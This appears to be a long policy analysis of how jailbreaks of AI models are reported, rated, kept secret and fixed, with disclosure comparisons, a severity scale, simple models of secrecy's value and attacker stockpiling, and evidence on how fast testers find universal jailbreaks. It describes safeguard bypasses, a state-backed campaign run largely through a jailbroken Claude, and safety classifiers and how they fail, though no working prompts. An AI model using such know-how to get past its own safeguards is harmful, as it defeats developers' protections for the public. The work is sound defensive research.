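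CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls for publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after they are first reported, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish earlier or later in special cases, such as when attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious. Even this well-known model of openness kept the most dangerous details secret. When CERT/CC introduced the deadline in 2000, it said it would continue to withhold exploits, the code or programs that show how to use a flaw, according to Government Technology.

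Anthropic sets similar deadlines when its models find flaws in other people's software. From January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will give software makers 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, unless a patch comes sooner. The current limit is 90 days. The company will generally wait about 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

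Outsiders who find weapons-related jailbreaks in Anthropic's models get no such date. This is partly justified because users of a hosted model get the repair automatically, while software users may need to know about a flaw to protect themselves. However, the repair doesn't help users of other models with the same flaw.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to adopt the older approach. As an immediate step, they would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. Developers would run their bounties all year and publish the criteria they use to grade a jailbreak's severity.

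For the medium term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would vet the people who submit jailbreaks and judge each jailbreak against a common standard. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. When the embargo ended, it would pay the finder from a fund that developers contribute to, and help the finder publish with credit. It would also publish statistics on how often people jailbreak each model, how serious the jailbreaks are and how long repairs take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how many days the embargo should last, but they describe past embargoes as lasting a few months.

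Parts of this system are already being built. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, including figures on how often a given kind of prompt produces the bad output. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts and built an open-source reporting tool. A user answers as few as six required questions and chooses recipients such as developers, security coordinators and incident databases. The researchers describe the tool as a demonstration that so far delivers reports to only a few organisations.

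One of FLARE-AI's connections is to CERT/CC, where specialists will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. FLARE-AI therefore helps deliver reports more than it keeps them secret, since what becomes public depends on who receives the report.

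*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends a permanent government process run by the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government. Officials would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and test them on other companies' models. They would then judge the severity, share the information within government, and authorise public disclosure in whatever way minimised the risk. This would let the government verify a jailbreak without relying on the developer's account. But the proposal sets no deadline for disclosure, so a cautious agency could keep a jailbreak secret indefinitely.

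Anthropic already runs one programme that collects jailbreaks without requiring an NDA. It covers jailbreaks that unlock the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and was launched after the US government's intervention took the model offline for a time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Finders may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

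Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast with the weapons bounty to outside pressure, not to any difference in risk, and the timing supports them. But the two fields do differ. Anthropic cites the security community's view that publishing software flaws responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, because it shows defenders what to fix. That reasoning applies only partly to jailbreaks that help people find such flaws, and even less to pathogens.

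### What each arrangement would publish, and when

| Arrangement | Who may receive the details first | What the public gets | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounty | OpenAI | Nothing from the finder without consent | No date |
| Anthropic weapons bounty | Anthropic | Nothing from the finder without consent, even after a fix | No date |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | General progress reports | No date for individual jailbreaks |
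| CERT/CC | Affected companies | A note describing the flaw | Usually 45 days after the report, patched or not |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave, revised NDAs | The developer, governments and other affected developers | A general account, without full prompts or harmful answers | After a fix or a set period |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave, clearinghouse | All affected developers and relevant government bodies, at once | The finder's account, within similar limits, and statistics for each model | When the embargo ends; length unspecified |
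| CNAS process | Two US agencies, then others in government | Whatever officials authorise | No deadline |
| FLARE-AI | Recipients the reporter chooses | Depends on the recipients' rules | Depends on the recipients' rules |
| Anthropic cyber channel | Anthropic and any other affected developer | The finder's account | On a date agreed with Anthropic |

The two camps disagree less about weapons topics than their language suggests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, with no end date. Unlike the current bounties, they would let the public have a general account and let the finder warn others.

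A time limit is hardest to defend when the developer still hasn't fixed the jailbreak by the end of the embargo. Attackers can then learn from even a general account that a search would be worthwhile. Extending the embargo avoids that, but a developer that can always get an extension has less reason to hurry. CERT/CC deals with this by keeping the deadline firm in ordinary cases and allowing exceptions for especially serious threats. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would probably qualify for an exception, so the deadline would be least firm for the flaws that most urgently need fixing.

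## How to estimate what a secret is worth

Making exceptions for especially serious jailbreaks requires an agreed way to judge severity. Nobody had one in June 2026, when Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release and the US government imposed the export controls that took the model offline. Anthropic called the flaw potentially narrow, while the administration stressed that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. CNAS noted, while the model was still offline, that the severity remained contested.

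In early July, after restoring the model, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a less restricted model for defensive security work. The scale rates a jailbreak at one moment, but deciding whether to keep a jailbreak secret also requires estimating what attackers and the developer will do over the following weeks.

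### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The scale has five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below it. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to find the band:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
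- **Breadth:** how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker who has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation is about expertise in using AI models. A jailbreak could take great skill at prompting and still produce work that professional hackers would value. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists a hundred supposed software flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out those three.

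If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Attackers who can get the same result from a scanner or another model lose nothing when the jailbreak stops working.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and it had found the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given attackers a new capability. A jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell today gives them no new capability, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

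The Amazon jailbreak seems to have offered attackers little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could repeat the comparison.

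Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's other examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, while a harmless exercise of the sort found in common tutorials gets CJS-0. The total sets a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise, for example, if the model's output is dangerous enough by itself, if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other unfixed flaws, or if the developer has no prospect of a fix.

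Adding the scores makes sense if each axis is roughly logarithmic, because adding logarithms multiplies the quantities behind them. A zero for breadth or discoverability then means the lowest level, which may still carry some risk. Capability gain needs its own rule because a true zero there makes the whole product zero.

### How the scale treats confidential jailbreaks

Under the draft, a jailbreak gets the full discoverability score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. According to Mitchell, a jailbreak that testers can find with standard effort scores in between.

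Because of that "and/or", a jailbreak can score zero just because it is confidential. Suppose a tester finds one in an afternoon by ordinary methods and reports it privately. It should get a middle or full score because it was easy to find, but a zero is also allowed because the tester kept it private. That zero is accurate over the coming weeks only if nobody else finds the jailbreak. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Keeping it private could not have stopped others from looking for it.

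Anthropic's outline of 30 June had no confidentiality clause. It gave a low score to techniques that required specialist knowledge and a high score to those already widely known and available online. The newer wording helps a developer decide what to fix first, since a flaw known to one trusted tester is less urgent than one on a public forum. But a developer could lower a jailbreak's score by persuading its finder to keep quiet, without making the model harder to jailbreak. The low score would then not be evidence that secrecy works, because the scoring is based on the assumption that it does.

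CNAS's proposed severity assessment includes a diffusion axis, which measures how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak. Its levels rise from a single sophisticated team, to moderately capable groups that share methods, to an openly published technique, and finally to an openly published prompt. A published technique ranks below a published prompt because its readers still have work to do. Since the axis also counts people who could reproduce a jailbreak without being told of it, an easy one would not automatically get the lowest rating if its finder kept it secret.

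Diffusion still describes only how widely a jailbreak is known when it is rated. One team may know it today and thousands of people may know it next month, and neither scale includes a forecast of how quickly it could spread.

### Severity and likelihood

Software security has had a similar problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 and which Anthropic cites as a precedent for its scale. A CVSS base score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes how US agencies and many companies nonetheless used the scores to set repair deadlines, and cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System partly addresses this by estimating the probability that attackers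 will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

An equivalent estimate for confidential jailbreaks would give the probability that someone else finds the technique before the developer fixes it. It would also have to account for where companies use the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

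Resilient Cyber also objects to AI developers maintaining the scale that rates their own models, and would prefer an independent standards group. The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a rating system covering capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The same objection applies to the Forum, which is the developers' industry body. In Gleave's experience, developers already dispute the severity of findings that testers bring them.

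### A simple calculation

The calculation that follows is this reference's own illustration, and its inputs are assumptions, not measurements. It uses three quantities:

- *W* is the patch window, in days from the tester's discovery to the fix.
- *m* is the average number of days an attacker would need to find the jailbreak alone.
- *G* is the attacker's capability gain per day of use, compared with their next-best route.

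*G* can be in any unit that suits the threat, such as successful break-ins per day. This estimate assumes that the fix works completely, and that until the attacker finds the jailbreak, they are equally likely to find it on any day of searching. The chance that they still haven't found it after *t* days is then e^(−*t*/*m*).

If the tester publishes the jailbreak immediately, the attacker can use it for all *W* days. If the tester keeps it secret, the attacker loses every day before they find it for themselves. Adding up the chance that they are still searching on each day of the patch window gives the average number of days that secrecy removes:

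days removed = *m*(1 − e^(−*W*/*m*))

The secret is worth *G* multiplied by this number. Subtracting the days removed from *W* gives the attacker's average use despite the secrecy.

Capability gain and breadth on the CJS scale are both relevant to *G*, and discoverability should reflect *m*. Ease of weaponisation affects how much of the patch window an attacker can use. If an attacker needs ten days to get a published technique working, only *W* − 10 days remain to use it. None of the four axes measures *W*, although reviewers can raise a rating when no fix is expected soon.

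Suppose the developer takes 30 days to fix the jailbreak. If an attacker needs 2 days on average to find it, secrecy prevents about 2 days of use and leaves 28. If the attacker needs 180 days on average, secrecy prevents about 27.6 days of use and leaves 2.4.

Secrecy may also slow the repair, as its critics argue. Suppose a developer would take 30 days to fix a published jailbreak but 120 days to fix a secret one. An attacker who needs 180 days on average to find the jailbreak can expect 32.4 days of use under secrecy and 30 under publication, so secrecy leaves the attacker slightly better off. The last column of the table gives the patch window beyond which secrecy becomes worse than publication with a 30-day fix.

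| Attacker's average search time (*m*) | Use removed by secrecy, 30-day fix | Use remaining | Break-even patch window under secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2.0 days | 28.0 days | 32 days |
| 30 days | 19.0 days | 11.0 days | 55 days |
| 180 days | 27.6 days | 2.4 days | 115 days |

If attackers would find a jailbreak in two days, keeping it secret does net harm when secrecy delays the repair by more than two days. If they would need six months, secrecy would have to make the repair take nearly four times as long to do net harm. Critics of secrecy therefore need to show that it delays repairs by more than the time attackers would spend searching.

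While the jailbreak is secret, a faster repair gives attackers less time to find it and less time to use it if they do. When *m* is 180, halving the patch window from 30 days to 15 cuts the attacker's expected use by about three-quarters, from 2.4 days to 0.6.

### When there is no gain or no fix

If *G* is zero, the secret is worth nothing, whatever the other numbers are. That would be true of the Amazon jailbreak for any attacker who could use one of the weaker models Anthropic tested. But establishing this took testing, and a developer may not know *G* when it first receives a report. It can reasonably keep the details secret while it compares the jailbreak with other tools, as long as the comparison is quick.

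The patch window can also be very short or indefinite. Within three weeks of Fable 5's release, while the government was keeping the model off the market, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Testers usually have less leverage than the government. Gleave reports that developers set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee to act on a finding.

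If the developer never fixes the jailbreak, secrecy only delays its use by an average of *m* days, after which the attacker can use it until the model is retired. If *m* is 180 and the developer retires the model after a year, the attacker can expect about 209 days of use instead of 365. If the jailbreak takes two days to find, secrecy would prevent only two days of use that year.

### When one use is enough

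Counting days makes sense for an attacker who needs the model repeatedly, such as a criminal running a long hacking campaign. It is a poor measure for weapons instructions. Someone who obtains dangerous answers in an afternoon keeps them after the developer repairs the model, so what matters is whether they find the jailbreak before the repair. The probability of that is

1 − e^(−*W*/*m*)

When *m* is 180, the attacker has about a 15% chance of finding the jailbreak during a 30-day patch window and a 49% chance during a 120-day one. If the tester publishes it, an attacker who is ready to use it is almost certain to succeed. So even with a 120-day delay, secrecy is much better than publication on this measure, although it was slightly worse when counted in days of use.

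This is a reason to accept slower repairs for the sake of secrecy on weapons topics but not on hacking, and only when the jailbreak is hard to find. If *m* is two days, the attacker is practically certain to find the jailbreak within 30 days. Even for hard-to-find jailbreaks, slower repairs help the attacker, since going from 30 days to 120 more than triples the chance of success.

### Leaks and partial disclosure

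An attacker may also learn of a jailbreak because somebody leaks the report. If leaks happen at a constant rate, with an average wait of *L* days, the two rates add up and the average time until the attacker has the jailbreak falls to

*m*′ = *mL* / (*m* + *L*)

Suppose 100 people can read the report, and each would leak it once in 20 years on average. The average wait for a leak is then 73 days. If an attacker would need 180 days on average to find the jailbreak alone, the average time until they get it by either discovery or a leak, *m*′, is about 52 days. With a 30-day fix, secrecy removes 22.8 days of use, modestly less than the 27.6 it would remove without leaks. If no fix ever comes, secrecy delays the attacker by 52 days instead of 180. Leaks therefore reduce the value of secrecy most when a secret must be kept for a long time.

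The same method gives a rough estimate of how much attackers gain when the public learns about a jailbreak but not how to carry it out. Suppose that announcing the jailbreak's type and severity helps attackers search for it and halves *m* from 180 days to 90. The announcement then gives an attacker only about two extra days of use if the patch window is 30 days, but about 21 if it is 120 days. Announcing the jailbreak after the fix gives attackers no extra days in this model, which assumes that the fix is complete.

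### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes that all attackers have the same known average search time. Real attackers differ in skill, and using one average for all of them overstates the value of secrecy. Suppose half of them need an average of two days to find a jailbreak and the other half need 358. The overall average is still 180 days, but with a 30-day fix, secrecy removes an average of 15.4 days per attacker, not 27.6. The figure is lower because secrecy hardly affects the skilled half, even though it almost completely stops the rest.

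Uncertainty about *m* has the same effect. A developer that thinks *m* is equally likely to be two days or 358 days should also expect secrecy to remove 15.4 days. A range this wide is realistic, because models differ greatly in how hard they are to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, describes a test of four leading models under identical conditions. The testers broke two of the models for under $300 each and did not break the other two.

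Secrecy is also worth less when attackers share what they find. If ten attackers search independently and each needs 180 days on average, the first will succeed after an average of 18 days. If a fix arrives after 30 days, secrecy removes an average of 14.6 days of use from each attacker when the first to succeed immediately tells the others, compared with 27.6 days when all ten keep their discoveries to themselves.

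The assumption of a constant daily chance is convenient but doubtful. Attackers learn from failed attempts, and a new search method can suddenly make old estimates of *m* far too long. Some attackers give up, which makes secrecy more effective than the formula implies.

Several jailbreaks may be available at once, so their values can't simply be added. As with Anderson's plentiful bugs, hiding or repairing one achieves little while attackers have another that works just as well. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, so developers should expect that another jailbreak always exists. The proof doesn't show how long it takes to find one, so *m* has to be estimated from records of how quickly people have found jailbreaks.

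## How quickly others find and share jailbreaks

The UK's AI Security Institute has published some of the most useful figures on search times. Its testers pose as attackers and try to extract answers that a company's rules forbid. They have found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). With these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards. The effort varied greatly:

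| What the institute compared | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About ten times as long |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

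The first row shows a 40-fold rise in expert effort, but its two figures measure different things. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the older model, whereas the seven hours for the later model included inventing a new attack. The comparison also covers only one pair of unnamed models, on one of the topics that companies defend most heavily.

Newer models aren't necessarily harder to break. Using attacks from a public competition, the institute found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, with ability accounting for about 10% of the variation. The institute thinks safeguard strength depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts in. A developer therefore can't assume that the average search time it estimated for one model will hold for the next.

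### The 2026 tests

In spring 2026, the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including tasks that the model carried out over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

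The next model, GPT-5.6, was no harder to jailbreak. OpenAI disclosed in its July 2026 safety documentation that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing so far, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, apparently with no loss of ability. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before release, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

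OpenAI had also run an automated search for jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a chip widely used for AI. It tried the best universal jailbreak from this search on a standard set of hacking tasks. When blocking was switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely affected the quality of the work. When the safeguards were on, the model solved 10.0% with the jailbreak at first and none after OpenAI strengthened them. A developer relying on the automated search alone would have thought its safeguards much stronger than the institute found them to be.

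Automated searches for jailbreaks may be getting better. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The evidence is thinner for the models of autumn 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's documentation for its November models. OpenAI observed that their resistance to jailbreaks had worsened and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, which Mowshowitz judged to be only a partial solution. OpenAI also rated both models "Critical" for hacking, a level it reserves for models that can, for example, find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

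The AI Security Institute's own tests of these models don't measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests with the hacking safeguards disabled, to measure what the models could do. By late October, the institute's blog had no post on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. The public figures on how long jailbreaks take to find therefore come from earlier models, although the newest ones can do more for attackers.

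### Long searches that found little

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month bounty in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers. The full reward required a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. However, the prototype also refused many harmless questions, so it was stricter than a product people would want to use.

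In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week, and 339 people spent a total of roughly 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak it. Four got it to answer all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to one.

A rough estimate from these totals assumes, as in the previous section, that every hour of searching has the same chance of success. If participants in the first trial had needed 1,000 hours on average, a fruitless search of 3,000 hours would have happened only about 5% of the time, so the true average was probably longer. The second trial produced one clear success in about 3,700 hours. Both 1,000 and 3,700 hours are more than a hundred times the roughly seven hours that an expert at the institute needed for its better-defended model.

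Some of that gap must come from differences between the systems and between the tests. But differences in skill could explain much of it, since a large bounty attracts many people who try for an evening and give up. If so, a few specialists need hours to find a jailbreak while most other people need months, similar to the mixed group of attackers in the previous section.

Models also differ greatly in how easily the same testers can break them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. FAR.AI did this by combining simple techniques that were already public, so it didn't need a leaked report.

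### The same jailbreak or another one

All these times measure how long people took to find *any* universal jailbreak, which can be very different from how long an outsider would take to find the particular one in a confidential report.

Suppose a model has 100 universal jailbreaks, all equally hard to find, and an attacker needs ten hours on average to find any one of them. Keeping a reported jailbreak secret would delay the attacker by only about ten hours, because any of the other 99 would also work. Finding the reported one would take 1,000 hours on average, so a developer that watched for its rediscovery would see very little and might overestimate how much secrecy delays attackers. The earlier calculation should therefore use the time to find any jailbreak that does the attacker's job.

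FAR.AI's two weaker models probably resemble this example. Secrecy could do much more to protect the models that FAR.AI's testers didn't break, because an attacker who missed the secret jailbreak might not find another.

Whether another jailbreak is good enough also depends on the attacker's task. OpenAI worries much less about jailbreaks that work for a single hacking task than about universal ones, because serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would get worse results, and the effort required would rise steeply. OpenAI reasons similarly about biological weapons. It expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with laboratory problems, so frequent refusals and account bans would get in the way. On this view, a universal jailbreak is still worth keeping secret even if narrow ones circulate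 freely. A narrow jailbreak is enough, however, for someone who wants a single fraudulent email.

The repeated tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that it had more than a handful of universal jailbreaks. OpenAI improved the system in response to the institute's reports, but the institute still found more in every round. OpenAI doesn't give separate times for each round, though, so the jailbreaks may have become harder to find.

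### What the testers have that attackers lack

We can't assume that criminals would find jailbreaks as quickly as the institute. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the institute's testers read the reasoning of the AI system that checks answers for danger, the exact wording of the policy it applies, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. An ordinary user sees little more than an answer or a refusal. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that keep probing, whereas the institute has permission to probe. And professional testers build up knowledge and techniques over many releases.

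OpenAI's account has no figure for how long the same testers would have needed without this help. The institute expects a novice to take "far longer" to develop an attack like its seven-hour one, but it gives no number either. How long attackers need without such help or expertise is the most important number for judging whether a short embargo is worthwhile.

If the six hours for GPT-5.5 is an average, an attacker as capable as the institute's testers, with the same access, would need less than one eight-hour day to find a jailbreak. Keeping a jailbreak secret for a 30-day patch window would deny this attacker less than a day of use. An attacker who is 40 times slower would need 240 hours, or 30 eight-hour days. By the earlier formula, secrecy would deny that attacker about 19 of the 30 days. The factor of 40 is only an illustration, but the case for a 30-day embargo looks good if the true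 factor is near 40 and poor if it is near 1.

States can probably overcome this handicap. An intelligence agency can hire people of comparable skill, open many accounts and keep trying for months. Even if it worked 100 times more slowly than the institute, it would need 600 hours, or about four weeks for a team of four. An embargo of a few weeks might delay such a team but would not reliably stop it. The handicap matters more for a lone amateur, unless somebody shares a jailbreak that the amateur can copy.

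### Open sharing

People began sharing jailbreaks almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen, Backes and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord, websites and elsewhere between December 2022 and December 2023. They traced the prompts to 131 communities and found 28 accounts that kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts worked about 95% of the time on the versions of ChatGPT they tested, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

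Those models had far weaker safeguards than the best current ones, so the success rates are out of date. The study still shows that a jailbreak can stay public and keep working for months. It also shows that sharing was organised, with a fairly small number of persistent people doing much of the refining and everyone else able to copy the result.

Later testing suggests that copying public jailbreaks remained useful well after 2023. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that some recent systems were vulnerable to basic, widely accessible jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. FAR.AI's 2026 result differs slightly because its testers combined public techniques and didn't depend on finding a finished prompt. A developer can block a prompt it sees on a forum, but people will still know how such prompts work and can build on that knowledge.

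People who find jailbreaks don't always share them. A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator usually publishes working prompts for new models, but decided in July 2026 to withhold one. The jailbreaks visible online are therefore only some of those that people have found.

Some jailbreaks may also be traded privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from Anthropic that a malicious researcher without a legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it on a black market. The jailbreak would then go to a buyer who intends to use it, with no public post to alert the developer. Counts of public posts don't measure how often this happens.

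Official testers share their results in much less detail. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for security researchers, noted that OpenAI disclosed the institute's findings on 9 July, the day GPT-5.6 went on general release. Readers learned that universal jailbreaks existed, what kind of work they unlocked and that experts had often needed only hours to find them, but not how to reproduce them. That was still enough for *Fortune* to compare the findings with the flaw that had taken Fable 5 offline. According to the newsletter, *Fortune*'s coverage made the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks look arguably worse, because they were universal and went beyond identifying vulnerabilities.

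### Use by criminals, terrorists and states

The clearest documented case involves a capable attacker. Anthropic (2025) reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had got past Claude's safeguards, used the model against roughly thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts as it identified them.

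The model's refusal safeguards failed, but monitoring eventually worked. Secrecy about known jailbreaks didn't prevent the campaign, though nobody can tell from one case how many others it prevented.

Less skilled groups are also interested in jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the terrorist group Boko Haram is reported to be training members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design new explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks for hacking.

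These reports show intent and some use, but not how much the models helped. They also don't show whether the users discovered, copied or bought the jailbreaks, and the value of secrecy depends on how they got them. The reported training suggests that Boko Haram's members learn at least partly from others, so this case counts in favour of withholding finished prompts.

### Jailbreaks saved for stronger models

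Known misuse may understate what attackers can do, because some of them could be saving their best jailbreaks. A July 2026 post, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, gives a simple model of how an attacker chooses between using a jailbreak now and saving it. Using it makes it easier for the developer to notice and fix. An attacker who waits may get to use it on a more capable model, but could lose it first if someone else reports it, the developer improves its classifiers, or it fails on the new model.

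The model needs three quantities, all in months:

- *w* is how long the attacker waits.
- *h* is the jailbreak's half-life, the time in which its chance of still working falls by half.
- *t* is the time in which AI capabilities double.

The chance that the jailbreak still works after the wait is 2^(−*w*/*h*). The model assumes that each doubling of capability adds the same amount of value, so a jailbreak that would earn a criminal $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Taking today's value as 1, the expected value of waiting is

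2^(−*w*/*h*) × (1 + *w*/*t*)

The first factor shrinks as the attacker waits and the second grows. The product is greatest when

*w* = *h*/ln 2 − *t*

or at zero, if that result is negative. The term *h*/ln 2 is simply the jailbreak's average life, so the rule is to wait for the average life of the jailbreak minus one doubling time.

The post sets *t* at 4.3 months, based on the research organisation METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. If a jailbreak's half-life is 12 months, its average life is 17.3 months and the best wait is about 13 months. By then the jailbreak has a 47% chance of still working and is worth about four times as much if it does, so its expected value is 1.9 times what the attacker would get today. With a half-life of six months, the best wait is 4.4 months and the gain is about 20%. With a half-life below three months, the attacker gains nothing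 by waiting. METR's November 2026 estimate of *t* is about 3.6 months, which would lengthen the 13-month wait to nearly 14.

The post concludes that developers may be overestimating their safeguards, because they see only the attacks that people are willing to reveal today. It says it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as some groups do with software flaws, but gives no direct evidence of this. It adds that some competent attackers may not have started looking for jailbreaks, because current models aren't useful enough to them yet.

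Several of the formula's assumptions are open to question. The value of misuse might level off or rise much faster than linearly. The attacker has to guess both *h* and *t*, and must expect the jailbreak to work on models that don't exist yet. The formula also assumes the attacker uses the jailbreak only once, but an attacker might use it quietly today and again next year if occasional use is unlikely to reveal it.

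The institute's results are also in tension with this model, because an attacker who can find a new universal jailbreak in six hours has little reason to save the old one. Hoarding makes sense only when jailbreaks are scarce, as they may be for the best-defended models and for attackers who lack the institute's skill and access.

When an attacker is saving a jailbreak and a tester independently finds it, the effect depends on how the developer learns of it and responds. If the tester reports it privately and the developer fixes it quickly, the attacker loses it without warning. If the tester publishes it first, the attacker learns that it will soon stop working, and in the model the best choice is then to use it immediately. If the tester reports it privately but the developer doesn't fix it, the attacker has no such reason to hurry, and the jailbreak may still work when a stronger AI model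 arrives.

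## Whether developers fix jailbreaks while they are secret

Reporting a jailbreak privately makes it unusable to attackers only if the developer then fixes the model. An embargo gives the developer time to do so but doesn't guarantee a fix.

### What a developer can change

The developer of a hosted model can respond to a jailbreak in three ways. It can train the model to refuse the requests the jailbreak got through, retrain or adjust the classifiers around the model, and restrict or ban the accounts of people who use the jailbreak.

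Classifiers are usually the quickest of these to change. OpenAI runs them in two stages on GPT-5.6. A fast classifier picks out conversations about hacking, biology or chemistry and passes them to a slower AI system, which blocks any answer it judges to break OpenAI's rules. On two of the three GPT-5.6 models, another classifier reads the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through for a further check. OpenAI has to train this classifier separately for each model because patterns of internal activity differ between models. Fixing it on one model therefore doesn't automatically protect the next.

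Training the model itself is less predictable, and a new model can lose some of the resistance an older one had even when its developer was trying to add more. OpenAI added training data for GPT-5.6 to strengthen weak spots in how earlier models had handled biology. On OpenAI's test of the most severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, responded safely 94.3% of the time, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It did improve on harmless questions, wrongly refusing about 1% of them, compared with about 8% for GPT-5.5.

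Banning an account stops one person but leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else. OpenAI calls this kind of enforcement "a coarse tool" because people defending computer systems often ask for the same help as people attacking them.

### How this differs from a software patch

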